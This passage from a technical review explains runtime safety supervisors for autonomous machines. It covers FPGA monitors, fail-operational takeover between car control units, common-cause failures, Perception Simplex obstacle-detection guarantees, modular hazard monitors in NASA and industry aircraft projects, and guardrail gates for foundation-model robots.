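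*Enhancing Trust in Autonomous Systems without Verifying Software* (2019), a Virginia Tech thesis, shows that FPGA monitors can also work on an off-the-shelf drone without physical modifications. The engineer writes each rule in temporal logic, the kind of notation Safe-ROS uses for its stopping rule, and implements it as a separate monitor on the chip. When the drone breaks a rule, the monitor overrides the flight software and keeps enforcing the correction. The monitor acts only after a violation, so the rule has to include a safety margin. The monitors may use the same sensors as the flight software.

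### Taking over when a control unit loses power

An FPGA that shares a power supply with the main computer will stop when that supply fails. A second unit with its own supply can keep running, but a complete spare is expensive. *An Approach to Cost-Efficient Fault Tolerance in Inherently Redundant Fail-Operational Systems* (Dörr, Sandmann and colleagues) instead uses spare capacity that a machine already has. The example is a car with an electric motor in each front wheel and a control unit for each motor. If one unit fails, the other can run a simpler controller for the failed unit's motor as well as its own.

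The team at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology placed a small circuit, which they call a proxy, between each control unit and its motor. The proxy normally passes messages between the two and keeps a copy of the control unit's internal variables. It also sends the unit a random number at regular intervals, and the unit has to transform it in a set way and return the result within half a millisecond. If the result is wrong or late, the proxy stops forwarding that unit's commands. It then signals the other unit to start the simpler controller from the stored variables.

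To test the takeover, Dörr and colleagues built a prototype without the car and cut the supply voltage of one control unit 300 times for each configuration. In the configuration that matched the wheel motors, the proxy sent a challenge every millisecond and stored 256 bits of internal variables. It detected the failure within 1.38 milliseconds, and the other unit took over within a further 3.19. The whole process took less than 4.6 milliseconds, whereas in the team's example a motor can remain uncontrolled for 50 to 100 milliseconds before a hazard may arise.

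The data connection limits this performance. Sending challenges less often reduces traffic but slows detection, which took up to 4.5 milliseconds with one challenge every 4 milliseconds. The team calculated that the chosen configuration could use 83 per cent of the connection's capacity during a takeover, and that doubling the number of stored variables would have raised this to 140 per cent.

The proxy checks only whether a control unit responds correctly to the challenges, not whether its motor commands are safe. A unit that answers every challenge correctly but calculates the wrong speed therefore stays in control. To catch this fault, a designer would have to add a Simplex monitor that checks the commands or the wheels' motion.

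The proxies must also be very reliable, because every command passes through one. Each proxy has three copies that vote on the output, so a random fault in one copy does no harm. In the prototype, however, all three copies were on one FPGA and would stop together if that chip lost power. The method assumes that the proxy's design contains no errors and that the two control units do not fail at the same time. The method is intended to keep the car controllable for seconds or minutes until it can stop.

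### What separation costs

Separate hardware usually adds little delay compared with the time needed to brake. At 20 metres per second, a car travels about 9 centimetres during a 4.6-millisecond takeover. In the S3A pendulum, the connection to the FPGA made message times vary by about 0.6 microseconds, although occasional delays were longer. Such delays matter more for machines that need a new command every few milliseconds.

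Weight and power matter most in small aircraft. Chen et al. and Nesti et al. both chose a single computer partly for this reason, but neither team measured how much weight or power a separate supervisor would have added. A supervisor does not need a duplicate of the main computer. The pendulum's supervisor used one core and one-eighth as much memory as the neural network's partition, so a much smaller board could probably run it.

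A separate supervisor can work without duplicate sensors if it reads the sensors itself and passes the data to the primary controller, as on the rover and in S3A. The primary controller then cannot alter what the supervisor receives. A second set of sensors can reveal a sensor fault that would otherwise mislead both the supervisor and the primary controller, but it adds weight, uses more power and creates a new source of false interventions. Two working LiDARs in different places will measure slightly different distances to the same obstacle, so the designers have to decide how much disagreement to accept.

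Two computers also have to agree on when each measurement was made. If a robot moves at 2 metres per second and one computer uses a reading that is 100 milliseconds older than the other's, their estimates of its position differ by 20 centimetres. The supervisor might then reject a safe command or accept a dangerous one. Timestamps or a shared set of readings reduce this problem. If a second unit has to take over a task, it also needs up-to-date copies of the first unit's variables. Sending these copies used most of the connection in the Karlsruhe prototype.

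An FPGA or a small processor can limit which safety checks a supervisor can run. Floating-point circuits, which computers usually use to handle fractions, take up a lot of space on an FPGA. Mohan and colleagues therefore expect a finished product to use a trusted microcontroller, which brings back a processor and software that engineers have to verify. The pendulum's index needs only a few multiplications and additions, so it would fit on a small chip. Black-Box Simplex simulates whole sequences of commands in every cycle and may need a processor as powerful as the primary controller's.

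### When is a partition enough?

None of these teams ran the same supervisor both in a partition and on separate hardware, so designers have to choose by asking what would happen if the shared chip failed.

A partition may be enough if the machine can reach a safe state without a working computer. For example, a warehouse robot can have spring-applied brakes that engage when the power fails, and a watchdog that cuts the power when the supervisor stops responding. The robot then stops if the chip stops working, so the partition mainly has to protect the supervisor from software faults. Besides the evidence that any supervisor needs, engineers would have to show that the hypervisor works correctly, that it reserves enough processor time and memory traffic for the supervisor, and that no device can write to the supervisor's memory. A small hypervisor makes this easier to show.

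A drone would fall in the same situation, and a fast-moving car with electronic steering would be unable to steer. These machines need a working controller after a processor fault or a power failure, which justifies separate hardware with its own power supply. That hardware must also be able to run the fallback controller and reach the actuators, because a separate monitor that can only warn the failed computer would not help.

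A processor that keeps running but calculates wrongly is a danger even to the warehouse robot, because it could corrupt both the primary controller's command and the supervisor's check while still resetting the watchdog on time. Some safety processors guard against this by running the same instructions on two cores and stopping if the results differ. With this protection, most such faults lead to a stop, and a verified partition may still be enough for the robot. If the chip lacks it, the supervisor should have its own processor.

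## What can still defeat a supervisor that has its own hardware?

A separate processor with its own power supply protects a supervisor from most faults in the primary controller's computer. But the supervisor and controller are still part of the same physical machine and work in the same surroundings, and the people who specified them may have shared a mistaken belief. A single fault or error that disables both is a *common-cause failure*. The table gives a warehouse-robot example for each thing they may share.

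| Shared item | Example of a failure | Measure against it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Dirt on the only LiDAR hides a pallet from both | Add a different type of sensor, such as radar, and stop if the view is blocked |
| Power | A short circuit in one computer pulls down the battery voltage for both | Use separate supplies with fuses, and brakes that engage without power |
| Clock | The shared clock jumps back, so old distance readings look new | Give the supervisor its own clock, and reject readings if the clocks diverge |
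| Network | A faulty camera floods the network and delays the stop command | Run a separate wire for the stop signal |
| Actuators | Worn brakes barely respond to either controller | Fit a second brake, and compare actual with expected deceleration |
| Design assumptions | Both teams assumed a dry floor, and the robot slides on spilled oil | Record each assumption, and monitor those that can change |
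| Safety requirement | The requirement mentions obstacles but not stairs, so nothing stops the robot from driving down them | Ask people outside both teams to analyse the hazards |

### How engineers look for common causes

A common-cause analysis starts with an accident and works backwards. The robot hits a pallet only if the primary controller commands an unsafe movement and the supervisor fails to stop it. Engineers then look for single events that could cause both failures:

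1. They list everything each side depends on, including calibration data, software libraries, cooling and maintenance.
2. They trace each item to its source and mark where the two lists meet. Two power supplies may draw on one battery, for example.
3. They look for events that could affect separate parts at once, such as heat, water, vibration or a technician who makes the same wiring mistake twice.
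4. For each common cause, they remove the connection, make sure that the failure leads to a safe state, or collect evidence that it is rare enough.
5. They test the result by cutting the supply, stopping the clock or flooding the network while the machine runs.

Spotorno, Fröhlich and Campos (2026), in *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale*, say the analysis must cover hardware, data, sensors, the software that prepares sensor data, and development tools. For example, a faulty compiler could insert the same error into two programs that different teams wrote. Spotorno and colleagues also warn that dividing a system into modules does not show that the modules are independent enough.

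The analysis can only find causes that somebody thinks of. Any causes it misses contribute to the probability of a common problem, which Littlewood and Rushby add to their bound.

### The perception problem

A supervisor that prevents collisions has to know where the obstacles are. The simplest way is to read the primary controller's list of detected objects, as Moller and colleagues plan to do, but the supervisor then misses the same obstacles as the primary controller. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reviewed four fatal crashes with public investigation reports and found that the software had missed an obstacle in three and disregarded a pedestrian in the fourth.

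Designers could instead give the supervisor its own cameras and neural network, but it would then be almost as hard to verify as the primary controller, and both networks might fail in the same difficult scenes. A second perception system can also detect obstacles that are not there. *HALO* (2025), which describes a safety architecture for autonomous racing, treats missed obstacles as highly critical but also warns that a car may behave erratically to avoid a phantom one. HALO's software detects opponents with a neural network, a geometric method and radar. The first two both rely on LiDAR, so only the radar could still detect an opponent if the LiDAR failed.

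Bansal and colleagues compromise by giving the supervisor a much easier perception task. The primary controller still recognises cars, people and signs, while the supervisor only checks whether something solid is in the way. They call this design *Perception Simplex*, having named it Synergistic Redundancy in an earlier version of their paper.

The supervisor does not need to identify an object, because a car that must avoid every obstacle only needs to know which areas obstacles occupy. It does not need an object's exact height either, as long as it can tell that a road sign is high enough to drive under. If an obstacle seems closer than it is, the car may brake needlessly, but if it seems farther away, the car may brake too late. The team therefore sets a limit only on overestimates of distance.

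### A detector with known limits

The supervisor uses Depth Clustering, an existing geometric algorithm with no neural network. A LiDAR has a vertical stack of lasers, and the algorithm assumes that the lowest beam hits the ground. It then calculates the slope from that point to where the next beam up lands. On a flat road the slope is close to zero, but it rises sharply where a beam hits the back of a car. If the slope changes by more than 10 degrees between neighbouring beams, the algorithm marks an obstacle.

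The beams spread apart with distance, so a low object far away can fit between them. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022) first worked out which obstacles the algorithm is certain to find. The result is a simple bound:

$$y \ge kx + b$$

Here $y$ is the obstacle's height, $x$ is its distance, and $k$ and $b$ depend on the LiDAR and the algorithm's settings. With the 64-beam LiDAR used in Waymo's public driving data, the minimum height stayed below half a metre throughout the sensor's 75-metre range.

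Once regulators or designers choose the smallest obstacle that the car must avoid, the bound gives the distance at which detection is certain. Subtracting a safety margin leaves the available stopping distance $D$. The highest safe speed is then

$$v_{\text{safe}} = \sqrt{(aL)^2 + 2aD} - aL$$

where $a$ is the car's deceleration and $L$ is the longest computing delay. This is the earlier stopping-distance formula solved for speed. In the team's simulation, with a 32-beam LiDAR, an obstacle 0.75 metres high, a deceleration of 7.5 metres per second squared and a delay of 10 milliseconds, the limit was 17.71 metres per second, or about 64 kilometres an hour. These values imply that detection is only certain from about 21 metres, although the LiDAR's range is 100 metres.

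The delay of 10 milliseconds is too optimistic. Bansal and colleagues measured worst cases of 38.4 milliseconds for obstacle detection and 9.8 milliseconds for the checks that follow. With the total delay of 48.2 milliseconds, the speed limit falls to about 17.4 metres per second. A LiDAR commonly takes 100 milliseconds to rotate, and if the supervisor may also have to wait that long for the next scan, the limit is about 16.7 metres per second.

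The supervisor compares the obstacles it detects with the primary controller's list. It brakes if the car might hit an obstacle that is missing from the list. If the obstacle is on the list, the supervisor leaves the response to the primary controller.

### How the detector performed

Bansal and colleagues tested the detector on 16 randomly chosen clear-weather scenes from Waymo's data, which contained 98,224 labelled obstacles. They excluded obstacles that posed no risk of collision and those so close that the roof-mounted LiDAR had no ground reading in front of them. Of the remaining 7,565, an automatic check counted 7,402 as detected. The team inspected the other 163 by hand and attributed 153 to inaccurate labels. The last ten were all the same vehicle in consecutive frames, which the detector had found but split into several pieces. The team therefore counted no genuine misses.

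Even if all 7,565 cases had been independent, zero misses would only suggest a miss rate below about one in 2,500, at 95 per cent confidence. Many cases showed the same object in successive frames, so they were less informative than that. The team also judged its own detector's doubtful cases.

For the second test, the researchers connected the supervisor to Apollo 5.0, Baidu's open-source driving software, in a simulator. The car started at 5 to 40 metres per second with another vehicle 10 to 100 metres ahead. They compared three set-ups, with ten runs for each combination of speed and distance, or 2,400 runs in all. In the first, Apollo drove alone. In the second, the car braked from the start, which gave the best possible safety result. In the third, the researchers introduced detection faults into the object list that the supervisor received.

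At starting speeds below 17.71 metres per second, the supervised car did as well as the car that braked immediately. Some crashes were unavoidable. At 15 metres per second, the car needs 15 metres to stop, so no supervisor could prevent a crash if the obstacle was only 10 metres away. Above 17.71 metres per second, the supervised car crashed more often than the car that braked immediately, but it still stopped safely in some runs, partly because Apollo's own commands slowed it down.

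This test used one kind of obstacle in one traffic situation. It supports the speed formula but does not show how often the supervisor would miss obstacles or falsely detect them on real roads.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers stationary obstacles and, by extension, those moving away from the car, but not a child who runs into the road or an oncoming car. The supervisor may still brake for these and reduce the impact speed.

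Haze cuts the LiDAR's range to a tenth and dense fog cuts it to a hundredth, according to Bansal and colleagues' rule of thumb. Haze would leave the simulated LiDAR with a range of 10 metres and lower the speed limit from 17.7 to about 12.1 metres per second. Dense fog would leave a range of 1 metre, but the lowest beam reaches the ground 3.9 metres away, so the detector would have no ground point to start from and the guarantee would not apply at any speed. The supervisor therefore needs a reliable way to measure visibility, which the researchers leave to other work.

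An obstacle also has to be wide enough for a beam to hit it, which means about 17 centimetres at 75 metres for the Waymo LiDAR. The mathematical analysis covers only how the program separates obstacles from the ground, but the complete program also filters noise and groups points into objects. An error in those steps could remove an obstacle that the earlier step had found.

The guarantee also excludes highly reflective, absorbent or transparent surfaces and deliberate attacks on the sensor. *MirrorGuard* (2026) used mirrors of up to 0.6 square metres to create phantom obstacles in real LiDAR recordings. In 216 scans that contained a phantom, one neural network labelled it a car 13 times and another did so 4 times. A geometric grouping method also turned the reflections into obstacles. The Perception Simplex detector cannot identify a phantom and dismiss it, so the supervisor would brake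 for one that was in the vehicle's path and missing from the primary controller's list.

A program that filters out reflections can prevent this, but it may also delete real objects. With the filter from *MirrorGuard*, one of the networks still detected 3,275 of the 3,296 real objects it had detected without the filter. Missing 21 may be acceptable in a primary controller, but in a supervisor each missed object could lead to a missed intervention, so engineers would have to verify the filter too.

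Finally, the supervisor relies on the primary controller to respond properly to every obstacle on its list. Bansal and colleagues describe a deer that jumps in front of the car. The supervisor brakes until the primary controller detects the deer, then releases the brakes, even if a collision follows. They defend this rule because hitting the deer may be better than a more serious crash with another vehicle. But under the same rule, the supervisor would not intervene if the planner received a correct object list and still drove into a parked car. Catching such bad plans would require a separate check.

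### Landing an air taxi

*Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (Bansal, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) adapts the design to an air taxi with a LiDAR underneath. If the primary controller misses an obstacle in the landing path, the supervisor makes the aircraft stop its descent and hover.

An error in the altitude estimate can make the supervisor miss an obstacle that covers the landing spot. The detector assumes that its first beam hits the ground, so for this case the supervisor compares the measured distance with the distance calculated from the aircraft's estimated altitude. If the aircraft is 30 metres above the landing spot and a crate 0.8 metres high stands there, the LiDAR measures 29.2 metres. With an alarm threshold of 0.5 metres, the 0.8-metre difference triggers the alarm. If the altitude estimate is half a metre too low, the difference shrinks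 to 0.3 metres and the supervisor misses the crate.

If the primary controller and the supervisor use the same altitude estimate, one error can affect both, even if the supervisor has its own LiDAR and processor. Engineers doing a common-cause analysis would find this connection in the second step, when they trace the altitude to its source.

### Can the supervisor use learned information safely?

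Perception Simplex can only respond to a missed obstacle by braking. In *Synergistic Simplex*, the supervisor sends the primary controller the limit its command would break and requests a new command. If the new command passes the check, the supervisor accepts it. Otherwise, the supervisor uses its own safe action. The car might then steer around the obstacle instead of stopping. The proof requires that the check never approves an unsafe command and that a safe action is always available. The second attempt takes time, so the supervisor must request it early enough to brake if it fails.

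The supervisor may also use lane-marking positions from a neural network, for example to judge which obstacles lie in the car's path. Safety standards normally prohibit using unverified information this way. *Synergistic Simplex* graphs the dependencies between functions and treats lane detection as independent if it neither sends anything to the primary obstacle detector nor receives anything from it.

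That independence concerns the flow of information between functions, which can still fail at the same time. Lane and obstacle detection can use the same sensor data. If low sun blinds a shared camera, the primary controller might miss a stopped car while the supervisor places that car in the wrong lane. Engineers would have to rule out such joint failures before relying on the lane markings.

### When two capable channels disagree

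A supervisor that can steer and plan its own route can also conflict with the primary controller. If the primary controller plans to pass an obstacle on the left and the supervisor plans to pass it on the right, either plan might be safe, but the average of the two leads into the obstacle. Voting cannot resolve the conflict either, because there are only two channels.

Törngren, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving*, avoid a vote by giving the two channels different responsibilities:

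| Source of danger | Primary controller | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Other road users, or faults in the brakes, steering or power | Detects and responds | No direct responsibility |
| Hardware or design fault in the primary controller | Detects its own errors | Checks the primary controller and takes over |
| Hardware or design fault in the supervisor | Notices that the supervisor's regular signal has stopped | Detects its own errors |
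| Common-cause fault | None | None |
| Limits of either channel's perception or other abilities | Unresolved | Unresolved |

The supervisor checks the primary controller's error reports and compares its planned path with the car's actual movement. It also uses its own sensors to estimate the risk over the next few seconds. If another driver cuts in and the risk exceeds a limit, the primary controller should start a safety manoeuvre. The supervisor takes over only if the primary controller does not start the manoeuvre or develops a fault during it. One channel is in full control at any time, so the system does not have to combine two plans.

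These rules do not settle which channel is right when only the supervisor detects an obstacle. Törngren and colleagues expect simpler, more cautious perception to catch some of the primary controller's misses, but also to cause false interventions. Perception Simplex resolves the disagreement by braking, which is reasonable if an unnecessary stop does little harm. A third sensor of a different type could help decide doubtful cases, but it would add its own errors.

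Törngren and colleagues also assign no channel to handle common-cause faults during operation and rely on good design to prevent them. Their supervisor has its own sensors but can also receive the primary controller's object list, and both channels use the same steering, brakes and power. They assume these shared parts can mostly tolerate faults but name a flat tyre as an exception. Their proposal includes no experiments, so it does not show how often its rules would select the right channel.

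### When stopping is not safe

A rule that brakes in doubtful cases and a fallback controller that only brakes both work only if the machine is safe once it stops, which depends on its surroundings. Törngren and colleagues warn that simply stopping could be risky, for example in a tunnel. A stationary warehouse robot becomes a hazard if it blocks an emergency exit during a fire. A hovering air taxi is safe only while its battery lasts. The supervisor therefore needs enough information about the surroundings to choose a suitable place to stop, and the fallback controller has to be able to get the machine there.

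Engineers call a system *fail-operational* if it can continue to work after a fault, usually with reduced abilities. A fail-operational car needs a fallback that can steer, brake, follow the road and avoid other vehicles until the car reaches a safe place. The fallback needs sensors, power and actuators that still work after the fault. Fraunhofer's *Architectures for Safe Automated Driving* (2024) reports that an industry and research working group used qualitative criteria to compare several designs for such cars. The group found that the most suitable designs combined a "doer" that drives, a "checker" that judges the doer and a separate fallback. It also found that a key difficulty is making these parts sufficiently independent.

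The fallback also has to stay reliable for much longer than a simple brake does. A car travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at 5 metres per second squared stops in 4 seconds. If it first has to drive 3 kilometres out of a tunnel at 15 metres per second, it needs 200 seconds, 50 times as long. An aeroplane an hour from the nearest runway needs its fallback for 900 times as long as the braking car.

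Suppose the fallback's hardware fails at random once in 10,000 hours on average. The chance that it fails during the 4-second stop is about one in nine million. It rises to one in 180,000 during the drive out of the tunnel and to one in 10,000 during the hour of flight. These figures exclude design errors, which become more likely to matter as the fallback meets more traffic, bends and changes in weather. A recoverable set calculated for straight-line braking would not cover such a journey.

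Once the primary controller has failed, the fallback may have no backup, so Törngren and colleagues allow designers to duplicate the supervisor if the vehicle needs it. A cheaper option in their design is for the supervisor to send the primary controller a regular signal. If the signal stops during normal driving, the primary controller can bring the car to a safe place before it needs the fallback. But the signal may continue even if the fallback's connection to the steering has broken, so engineers also have to test that connection regularly.

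## How is a supervisor built from modules that can be replaced one at a time?

A fallback that has to drive a car out of a tunnel must deal with traffic, bends and road edges as well as the obstacle straight ahead. If one program handles all of these, the supervisor can become as hard to verify as the primary controller. Mark Skoog, then head of autonomy research at NASA's Armstrong Flight Research Center, made this point in the Aviation Week podcast *Giving Autonomous Aircraft a Moral Compass* (2021). His team gave each hazard its own monitor, much as a pilot checks the ground and then the traffic.

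### One module for each hazard

A hazard module combines a monitor for one danger with the action that counters it. Engineers can replace one module without reopening the others only if each has a declared interface. Here is an invented set for the warehouse robot, with the same braking deceleration as before, 2 metres per second squared:

| Module | Input | Limit | Response time | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
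| Speed | Commanded speed | 2 m/s | Same control cycle | Cap the command |
| Collision | Distance to the nearest obstacle ahead | 1.4 m | 0.2 s | Brake fully |
| Boundary | Position on the floor plan, accurate to 0.3 m | 1.7 m from the edge | 0.2 s | Brake fully |
| Force | Force on the gripper | 100 newtons | 0.02 s | Open the gripper |

The boundary limit is the 1.4-metre stopping distance plus the position error. A robot that carries glass might need a different force module, which engineers could install without changing the collision code.

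Removing a module can leave a hazard uncovered. *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, describes a rule for aircraft that guards against this. At every operating point, at least one monitor must be able to detect misbehaviour and at least one fallback must be able to keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, engineers must add it or prohibit operation at that point.

### Contracts between modules

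An *assume-guarantee contract* states what a module guarantees if certain assumptions hold. The collision module guarantees that the robot stops before a stationary obstacle, assuming that the robot never exceeds 2 metres per second and that its brakes achieve the stated deceleration. The speed module guarantees the speed limit, and brake tests support the assumption about deceleration. With its speed capped, the robot needs 1.4 metres to stop, instead of the 1.63 metres it needs when the primary controller can accelerate during the delay.

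Phan, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, combine such contracts with this rule:

$$\frac{\langle p\rangle\, M_1\, \langle q\rangle \qquad\quad \langle \text{true}\rangle\, M_2\, \langle p\rangle}{\langle \text{true}\rangle\, (M_1 \parallel M_2)\, \langle q\rangle}$$

Engineers separately prove the two facts above the line. Module $M_1$ guarantees $q$ if $p$ holds, and module $M_2$ guarantees $p$ without assuming anything. The conclusion below the line is that the two modules running together guarantee $q$. For the robot, $M_1$ is the collision module, $M_2$ is the speed module, $p$ is the speed limit and $q$ is the absence of collisions. The full rule also includes how often each module updates.

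A replacement module fits if its contract assumes no more than the old one's and guarantees at least as much. If somebody installs a speed module that allows 2.5 metres per second, the robot needs 2.06 metres to stop, so the collision module's limit of 1.4 metres is too short. Engineers can find this mismatch before the robot moves by comparing the contracts.

The form of a contract depends on what the module does. In *Runtime Assurance for Complex Autonomy*, Schierman suggests limits on tracking error for the controllers closest to the actuators and temporal logic for mission planning. Contracts should also cover shared resources. A new module whose output is correct could still slow the others by overloading the memory, as the attack on the container drone did.

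### A rover that must not run out of power

In the *Component-Based Simplex Architecture*, several components each have their own primary controller, fallback controller and decision module, and contracts connect the components. Phan and colleagues applied it to a simulated Quickbot, a small wheeled rover that has to visit a list of targets without hitting an obstacle or running out of battery. The rover has no map, and the only charging stations it can locate are those it has passed.

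One component, mission planning, chooses the next target. Another, navigation, steers the rover there. Mission planning's fallback sends the rover back to the last charging station, and navigation's fallback retraces the recorded path. Mission planning switches to its fallback when

$$B \le E_{\text{step}} + E_{\text{turn}} + E_{\text{back}} + (1+\varepsilon)F$$

where $B$ is the energy left in the battery and $F$ is the energy used since the last station. $E_{\text{step}}$ is the most the rover can use before the next decision, $E_{\text{back}}$ is the cost of undoing that step, and $E_{\text{turn}}$ is the cost of turning round. The allowance $\varepsilon$ covers a return trip that takes more energy than the outward one.

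The last term comes from navigation's contract, which requires the return trip to use no more than $(1+\varepsilon)F$. Phan and colleagues could therefore derive the switching rule without examining how navigation works. Engineers could rewrite the navigation software and keep the rule, as long as the new version met the same limit.

However, only navigation's fallback meets that limit. Navigation's primary controller may take any route. This is harmless while mission planning uses its own primary controller, because the contract limits the return trip only after mission planning has switched. If mission planning switches but navigation does not, the switch breaks mission planning's own assumption about navigation, and the rover may take too long a route to the charger and run out of battery. Phan and colleagues solve this with *coordinated switching*, in which one decision module signals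 the other directly so that both components switch together.

The rover could also hit an obstacle on the return trip. The team considered having it turn on the spot and drive straight from one recorded point to the next, but this would cut corners and could lead it into an obstacle it had steered around on the way out. They instead chose a controller that reproduces the recorded curves as closely as possible. The obstacles do not move and a separate supervisor inside navigation keeps the outward path clear, so the return path is clear too.

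In the simulation, the rover turned back with 29.07 of its 100 units of energy and reached the charger with 0.07 left. Phan and colleagues present this as evidence that their switching rule is tight, meaning that the rover doesn't turn back earlier than necessary. But they set $\varepsilon$ to zero because they assumed perfect sensors and actuators. Underestimating the energy needed for the return trip by a quarter of one per cent would have emptied the battery, so a real rover would need a value of $\varepsilon$ based on measurements.

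Without contracts, a single decision module would have to consider every combination of primary and fallback controllers. With $n$ components there are $2^n$ combinations, or 1,024 for ten components, and each would need its own recoverable set for the whole machine. Replacing one fallback controller would mean recalculating half of these sets.

### When two modules call for opposite actions

Two modules can each meet their own contract and still conflict. Suppose a fixed-wing drone is flying at an altitude of 100 metres. One module enforces an altitude limit of 120 metres. Another detects a ridge 130 metres high and requests a climb to 140 metres to clear it by 10 metres. Climbing at 5 metres per second, the drone reaches the altitude limit after 4 seconds, and the altitude module requests level flight. If the decision module followed the latest request, the drone would fly into the ridge.

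With *fixed priority*, the designers decide in advance that avoiding terrain matters more than staying under the altitude limit, so the drone breaks the limit to clear the ridge. This rule is simple to verify, but the right order of priority depends on the reason for the limit. Breaking a noise rule for a few seconds does little harm, but climbing into a helicopter route could kill people.

*Joint optimisation*, like the correction method, treats both limits as constraints and looks for a command that satisfies them together. It might find a gentle turn around the end of the ridge. In a narrow valley there may be no such command, so the designers still have to decide which limit takes priority. A new module adds another constraint, which could rule out the last safe command, so engineers have to check all the constraints together again. Phan and colleagues consider one optimisation design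 for robot teams less flexible than Simplex, although they did not compare the two experimentally.

A *common fallback* is a single manoeuvre that the system performs whichever module intervenes. For the drone, it could be a level circle. At a bank angle of 45 degrees, the radius is about 41 metres, so the drone needs roughly that much clear space ahead and 82 metres to one side, plus an allowance for delay. The drone stays at 100 metres and breaks neither limit. Engineers only have to verify one manoeuvre, but they must verify it against every hazard, and each module has to intervene while the circle is still possible. The drone also abandons its route even when a small correction might have been enough.

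Modules that rely on different manoeuvres can also intervene too late. Suppose the drone is 60 metres from the ridge, too close to climb over it, with a cliff on its left and another aircraft on its right. The terrain module does not intervene because a right turn would avoid the ridge, and the traffic module does not intervene because flying straight on would avoid the aircraft. Each module classifies the drone as recoverable, but no manoeuvre avoids both dangers. A state in both modules' recoverable sets is therefore not necessarily recoverable. The modules have to test the same manoeuvre or report to the decision module which manoeuvres remain possible.

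### Ranking by consequence

NASA's Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture (EVAA) sets priorities by predicted harm instead of a fixed order of modules. Each monitor estimates what will happen if it does not get control, and a central function called the "moral compass" selects the monitor with the worst predicted outcome. According to NASA's *Resilient Autonomy Project Develops EVAA Software*, the rules put people before property and property before the mission, so the software may sacrifice an uncrewed aircraft to avoid hitting a crewed one. Under these rules, an altitude limit in the ridge example would outrank the drone's survival if it protected a helicopter, but not if it only reduced noise.

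The monitors take the ranking from a separate set of rules, so an authority could change the rules without changing how a monitor detects terrain. The monitors also request manoeuvres instead of controlling the aircraft directly. Hook and Skoog, in *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, describe a "command coupler" that translates each request for the autopilot. They argue that several simple monitors are more robust and easier to verify than one complex monitor. But using several monitors requires a switch with several positions and rules for setting it.

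NASA began flight tests in May 2017. Skoog's presentation *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration* shows a test near a 600-foot obstacle and a no-fly zone, in which control passed between route following, a geographic boundary module and a ground-collision module. The test shows that the modules could hand over control, but not how reliably, because the presentation does not give the number of runs or the distances. Selecting the most serious hazard also does not guarantee the best manoeuvre, since a left turn and a right turn might both avoid the ground while only one stays out of the no-fly zone. A diagram of the second phase adds a list of manoeuvres that are no longer viable, ranked by consequence.

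By 2021 the team was using the same collision-avoidance code for aircraft, terrain, obstacles and airspace boundaries. Skoog estimated in the podcast that they could add weather avoidance and have it running in a simulator in less than four weeks. Sharing code leaves engineers less to verify, but one error in the shared code could disable several modules at once.

Skoog's company, Level 5 Autonomy Labs, later worked with the defence company Shield AI on a multi-monitor supervisor for Hivemind, Shield AI's autonomous flight software. The only account used here comes from the company itself. In Logan (2025), in *Resilient Shield*, a Shield AI engineering director reports three tests from 2025:

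- In June, a Cessna 170 carried the ground-collision module, which issued "Pull Up" alerts for simulated terrain.
- In August, Hivemind steered a remote-controlled aircraft towards simulated terrain, and the module intervened to prevent the impact.
- In November, a Bearhawk 5 flew with modules for both terrain and traffic. With terrain nearby and another aircraft on its right, it turned left and climbed.

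The November test is the closest to the ridge example, but a single manoeuvre avoided both dangers in that test. The test therefore did not show what happens when the supervisor must break one limit to keep another. Logan does not report the number of runs, the separation distances or the number of false interventions, and nothing in the account comes from an independent evaluator. The company said it intended to offer the system to customers by mid-2026.

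### Several monitors for one hazard

Designers can also use several modules to measure the same thing. The aerospace company Collins Aerospace did this for an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway. A neural network uses camera images to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, a company presentation, describes three monitors that estimate the same distance without a neural network:

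- The GPS monitor adds up measured velocities and is normally the preferred source.
- The vision monitor finds the painted line with conventional image processing. It takes over if GPS is unavailable or has the larger expected error.
- The inertial monitor adds up measured accelerations and serves as a reserve if both of the others are unavailable.

A selector chooses among the three estimates, and a contingency manager then orders normal speed, slow speed or a halt, depending on where the aircraft is and where it would stop. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates. This avoids some unnecessary stops on a runway, where a stationary aircraft is itself a hazard. A fourth monitor checks whether the camera images resemble the network's training data, which helps determine when the aircraft can resume after slowing or stopping.

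The team checked the contracts between components with a tool called AGREE. They generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with a proof of correctness. To provoke failures, they tested at four in the afternoon with a network trained only on morning images, and at noon with one trained only on afternoon images. Cofer reports that the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. These are again company claims, and the presentation does not give the number of trials or a failure rate.

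The three monitors are also not fully independent. The vision monitor's estimate can reset the GPS monitor's position, and the inertial monitor starts from the better of the other two estimates. If the vision monitor mistakes a crack or a tyre mark for the centreline, the error could spread to the other two. The inertial monitor's contract therefore has to assume an accurate starting position, and engineers who replace the vision monitor have to show that the new one provides it.

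### Gates for plans and actions

Limits on distance and speed do not cover every danger when a robot follows spoken instructions. A household robot might put a hot pan on a wooden table without colliding with anything or exceeding a force limit. Robots increasingly choose their actions with *foundation models*, large networks trained on broad collections of text, images or other data. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a supervisor that checks the meaning of a plan as well as the physical motion.

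They call for two kinds of modularity. *External modularity* separates the supervisor from the foundation model: the two should not share parameters or training objectives, and should share as little training data as possible. *Internal modularity* divides the supervisor into parts with separate tasks and explicit interfaces, so that engineers can test and replace each one. Some parts assess risk in the robot's perception, plans and commands. Two others act on the results:

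- The *decision gate* checks a plan before the robot starts. If the plan is too risky, the gate rejects it and asks for a new plan or for clarification from the user.
- The *action gate* checks each motor command and changes it if the motion would break a physical limit. It works even if the decision gate has approved a bad plan.

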